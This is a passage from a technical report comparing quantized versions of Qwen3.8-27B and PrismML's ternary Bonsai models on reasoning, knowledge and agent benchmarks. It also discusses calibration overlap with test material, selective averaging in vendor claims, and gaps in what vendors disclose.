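| Unsloth | 2.88 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 82.3 |
| GSQ and RCO | 2.75 | 75.7 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 82.3 |
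| GSQ and RCO | 2.50 | 74.5 | 96.7 | 84.9 | 76.6 |
| Unsloth | 2.49 | 73.8 | 86.7 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

The files' five-task averages all lie within two points of each other, and six of the seven quantized versions score slightly higher than the original. The 2.75-bit version has the best average, but it lost 3.5 points on GPQA-Diamond.

Unsloth's 2.49-bit file scored half a point lower than the original on the commonsense tasks, but it answered only 151 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, compared with 178 for the original. The GPQA-Diamond gap is nearly four standard errors even in an unpaired comparison, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. After correcting for guessing, the file kept 79% of the original's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and 99% on the commonsense tasks. On AIME 2025, it solved 26 of the 30 problems, while the original solved all 30.

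Perplexity was a better guide to reasoning performance than the commonsense average, but it also failed in one important case. Unsloth's 2.49-bit file had a lower C4 perplexity (12.78) than the 2.50-bit GSQ version (12.98) but did worse on all three reasoning tests.

The comparison between the two producers is less certain than the comparison between tests. ISTA-DASLab chose the benchmarks and tested its rival's files itself. Its 2.50-bit version leads by 8.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is about two standard errors, and by 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench, which is about one. For its separate 3-bit release, the group used a calibration mixture that included 20% science, 17.5% code and 13.5% mathematics. If the smaller files used similar text, part of their lead may come from calibration on material that resembles the tests, an effect Jiang and colleagues found with other methods.

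### One model from 4 bits down to 1

Independent tests of Qwen3.8-27B cover a wider range of precision and include tasks that take many steps. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał (2026) tested several of Unsloth's versions of the model on GPQA-Diamond, IFBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains 89 tasks in which the model acts as an agent by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. The model had up to three hours and 98,000 tokens of context for each task.

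The post presents most scores as charts. The table summarises them in words and adds bits per weight, estimated from the file sizes.

| File | Size (GB) | Bits per weight | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 29 | 8.6 | little change | no change | not tested |
| Q4_K_M | 17 | 5.1 | little change | no change | same as 16-bit |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 | 3.2 | slightly lower | no change | clearly lower |
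| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 | 1.8 | near guessing | – | – |

The 16-bit scores matched those Qwen's developers had reported, which makes a faulty test set-up less likely. Down to the "4-bit" file, the amount of reasoning Migdał allowed affected GPQA-Diamond scores much more than the precision of the weights did.

At "2 bits", the loss was larger on longer tasks. IFBench answers took about 4,000 tokens and showed no loss, GPQA-Diamond answers took about 8,000 at the highest setting and showed a little, and the long agent tasks showed the most. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but the tests also differ in subject and difficulty. On tasks that both versions solved, the 2-bit version took as many turns as the original but wrote about a quarter more tokens.

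Migdał judged the "1-bit" file useless on these benchmarks. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell with longer reasoning, while the other versions' scores rose. Longer reasoning would lower a model's score if the model made errors faster than it corrected them.

The 4-bit file matched the original on Terminal-Bench, which rules out a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of several points. Migdał does not report the number of repeat runs, and the error bars are Wilson 95% intervals, which depend only on the score and the number of tasks. A model that solves 62 of 89 tasks has an interval from about 59% to 78%. Comparing the two versions task by task would narrow the uncertainty about the difference between them, and repeated runs would show how much each version's score varies from run to run.

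Factual knowledge seems to decline in a similar way. In Quesma's *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, files of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B with 5 or more bits matched the original, 3-bit files did worse, and 2-bit files did worse still.

### Bonsai and the limits of an average

A model about the same size as the failed 1-bit file can work much better. In September 2026, PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Its file is 5.9 GB, compared with 6.2 GB for UD-IQ1_S.

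Every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale, so the base size is log₂ 3 + 16/128 = 1.71 bits per weight. PyTorchKR's *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's white paper, reports that about 0.1% of the parameters, mostly in the parts that carry information from one token to the next, stay at 16 bits, which raises the average to 1.72 bits, and that the practical file format brings it to 1.76. The model also uses Hadamard rotations in blocks of 1,024, which the first Bonsai 27B, released two months earlier, did not use.

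PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that the model averages 83.9 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 85.4 for the original. The advertised 98.2% is the first average divided by the second.

| Category | Tests | Original | Bonsai 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| Programming | 4 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Instruction following | 2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 3 | 86.7 | 84.0 |
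| Agents and tool use | 2 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| Images | 5 | 81.6 | 78.6 |

These scores are far better than the usual results of post-training methods below 2 bits. The tests also include mathematics problems with long written answers, so the model's success is not limited to multiple choice. But only two of the 20 tests involve tools, and none is a long software task. PyTorchKR notes that results on the white paper's separate tests of long agent tasks were much less favourable than the average.

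PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, from November 2026, shows how large the difference was in the company's next 27B model by comparing both versions with the original. The share of the original's score that each version kept is in brackets.

| Test | Original | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 (55%) | 90.5 (97%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 (75%) | 75.6 (94%) |
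| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 (75%) | 60.1 (85%) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 30.1 | 0 (0%) | 27 (90%) |
| τ³-Bench | 72.8 | 69.1 (95%) | 73.9 (102%) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.6 | 83.8 (96%) | 83.0 (95%) |
| BigCodeBench | 61.5 | 57.2 (93%) | 60.3 (98%) |

Bonsai 2 kept 96% of the original model's score on LiveCodeBench, which tests writing programs for stated problems, but 75% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing existing software. It kept 55% on AppWorld, which requires sequences of actions in simulated applications, and solved no tasks on DeepSWE. PrismML had called this model practically "lossless" in September. According to the November post, the new version also addresses excessive thinking and repetitive loops in its predecessor.

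Bonsai 2.5 has the same 5.9 GB footprint as Bonsai 2, so a shortage of bits cannot explain most of Bonsai 2's losses on agent tasks. But its improvement does not prove that the original ability survived in the ternary weights. If PrismML trained Bonsai 2.5 on agent tasks, the model may have relearned part of what it had lost, and the original model received no matching training for comparison.

The first Bonsai generation had already shown uneven losses across tasks. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports that the mathematics score fell from 95.3 for the original Qwen3.6-27B to 93.4 with ternary weights and 91.7 with 1-bit weights, while agent and tool-use scores fell further, from 80.0 to 74.0 and 66.0. With an ordinary 2-bit file, a high score on general exam questions can hide even larger losses on harder tasks. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that one such file scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux,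 a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, but only 57.5 on the 2026 AIME problems and 56.4 on LiveCodeBench. The ternary version scored between 87.5 and 90.8 on AIME.

The Bonsai 2 model card may make the model look better than it should by comparing it with a relatively weak 2-bit file. According to KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), the card lists a 4-bit file of 17.6 GB that keeps 98.7% of the original model's average score and a common 2-bit file of 9.4 GB that keeps 84.1%. In ISTA-DASLab's tests, Unsloth's 9.8 GB file kept 97.7% of the original's average over AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The benchmarks differ, but the gap suggests that the card's 2-bit file was not the strongest available at about that size.

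Outside tests of Bonsai 2 are few and small. The day after the release, KIberblick found no independent measurement of the benchmark scores. A week later, *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared it with a 4-bit file of the same model on 47 messages. For each message, the model had to choose a tool, a mode and a scope. The scope depends on whether the message refers to earlier conversation.

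| Correct out of 47 | 4-bit file | Bonsai 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 28 | 28 |
| Mode | 24 | 27 |
| Scope | 28 | 18 |
| All three | 19 | 12 |

The whole gap came from scope, and 23 of Bonsai's scope errors were the same wrong label. Such a consistent error is unlikely to be random noise, and both models repeated all their answers in a second pass. But 47 items from one person's application are not enough to establish a general weakness in tracking conversations. Bartlett also switched off the models' written reasoning, while PrismML's scores come from tests with reasoning on. Bonsai 2 produced 77.6 tokens per second, compared with 42.1 for the other model.

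### Models released at 4 bits by their developers

Some developers now publish 4-bit weights themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. Jokar examined such releases and found that developers of the large mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026, which use only part of their weights for each token, do not rotate or rescale the weights before quantizing them to 4 bits. They give small groups of weights their own scales, keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision, and in some cases use QAT. Other developers have released AWQ versions or versions with SpinQuant's rotations.

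Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, seems to follow the same trend. Unsloth says its 1-bit version of Kimi K3 is 62% smaller than the original, while its 1-bit Qwen3.8-27B is 89% smaller. If both versions use roughly 1.8 bits per weight, the published Kimi K3 must already be stored at between 4 and 5 bits per weight.

These releases show that developers consider 4-bit weights good enough for their main product, but they provide much less evidence about how much accuracy is lost. When a developer publishes only the 4-bit weights, as OpenAI did for most of gpt-oss, outsiders have no full-precision original to compare them with. A high benchmark score shows that the model is capable, but a 16-bit version might have scored higher. The "16-bit" gpt-oss-20b in the Bangla study was probably the published 4-bit weights expanded to 16 bits.

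### Gaps in the evidence from releases

Vendors also differ in how much they disclose. ISTA-DASLab publishes its code and the format assigned to every weight matrix, so others can check how it built each file. Unsloth shares its calibration statistics and says it does no retraining, but describes its improved choice of layers only in general terms. PrismML specifies the number format in its announcements and refers readers to white papers for the compression process. Where the method is unclear, readers cannot tell whether a good score comes from the number format, the calibration data or further training.

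The measured loss from quantization can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the model. Bonsai 2 kept 98% of the original model's score on the 20 benchmarks in PrismML's headline average, but far less on several agent tests outside it. Averaging tests together can also hide losses. PrismML's September suite includes AA-LCR, which has long inputs, but the announcement averages it with two other tests, so a weakness on long documents would be hard to see.

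Released files can also change while keeping the same name. Unsloth replaced its Qwen3.8-27B files on August 19, 2026, a week before Migdał published results for the older ones. The UD-Q2_K_XL file is now 9.8 GB instead of 10.7 GB and was made with a different recipe, so Migdał's 2-bit results do not apply directly to the current file.
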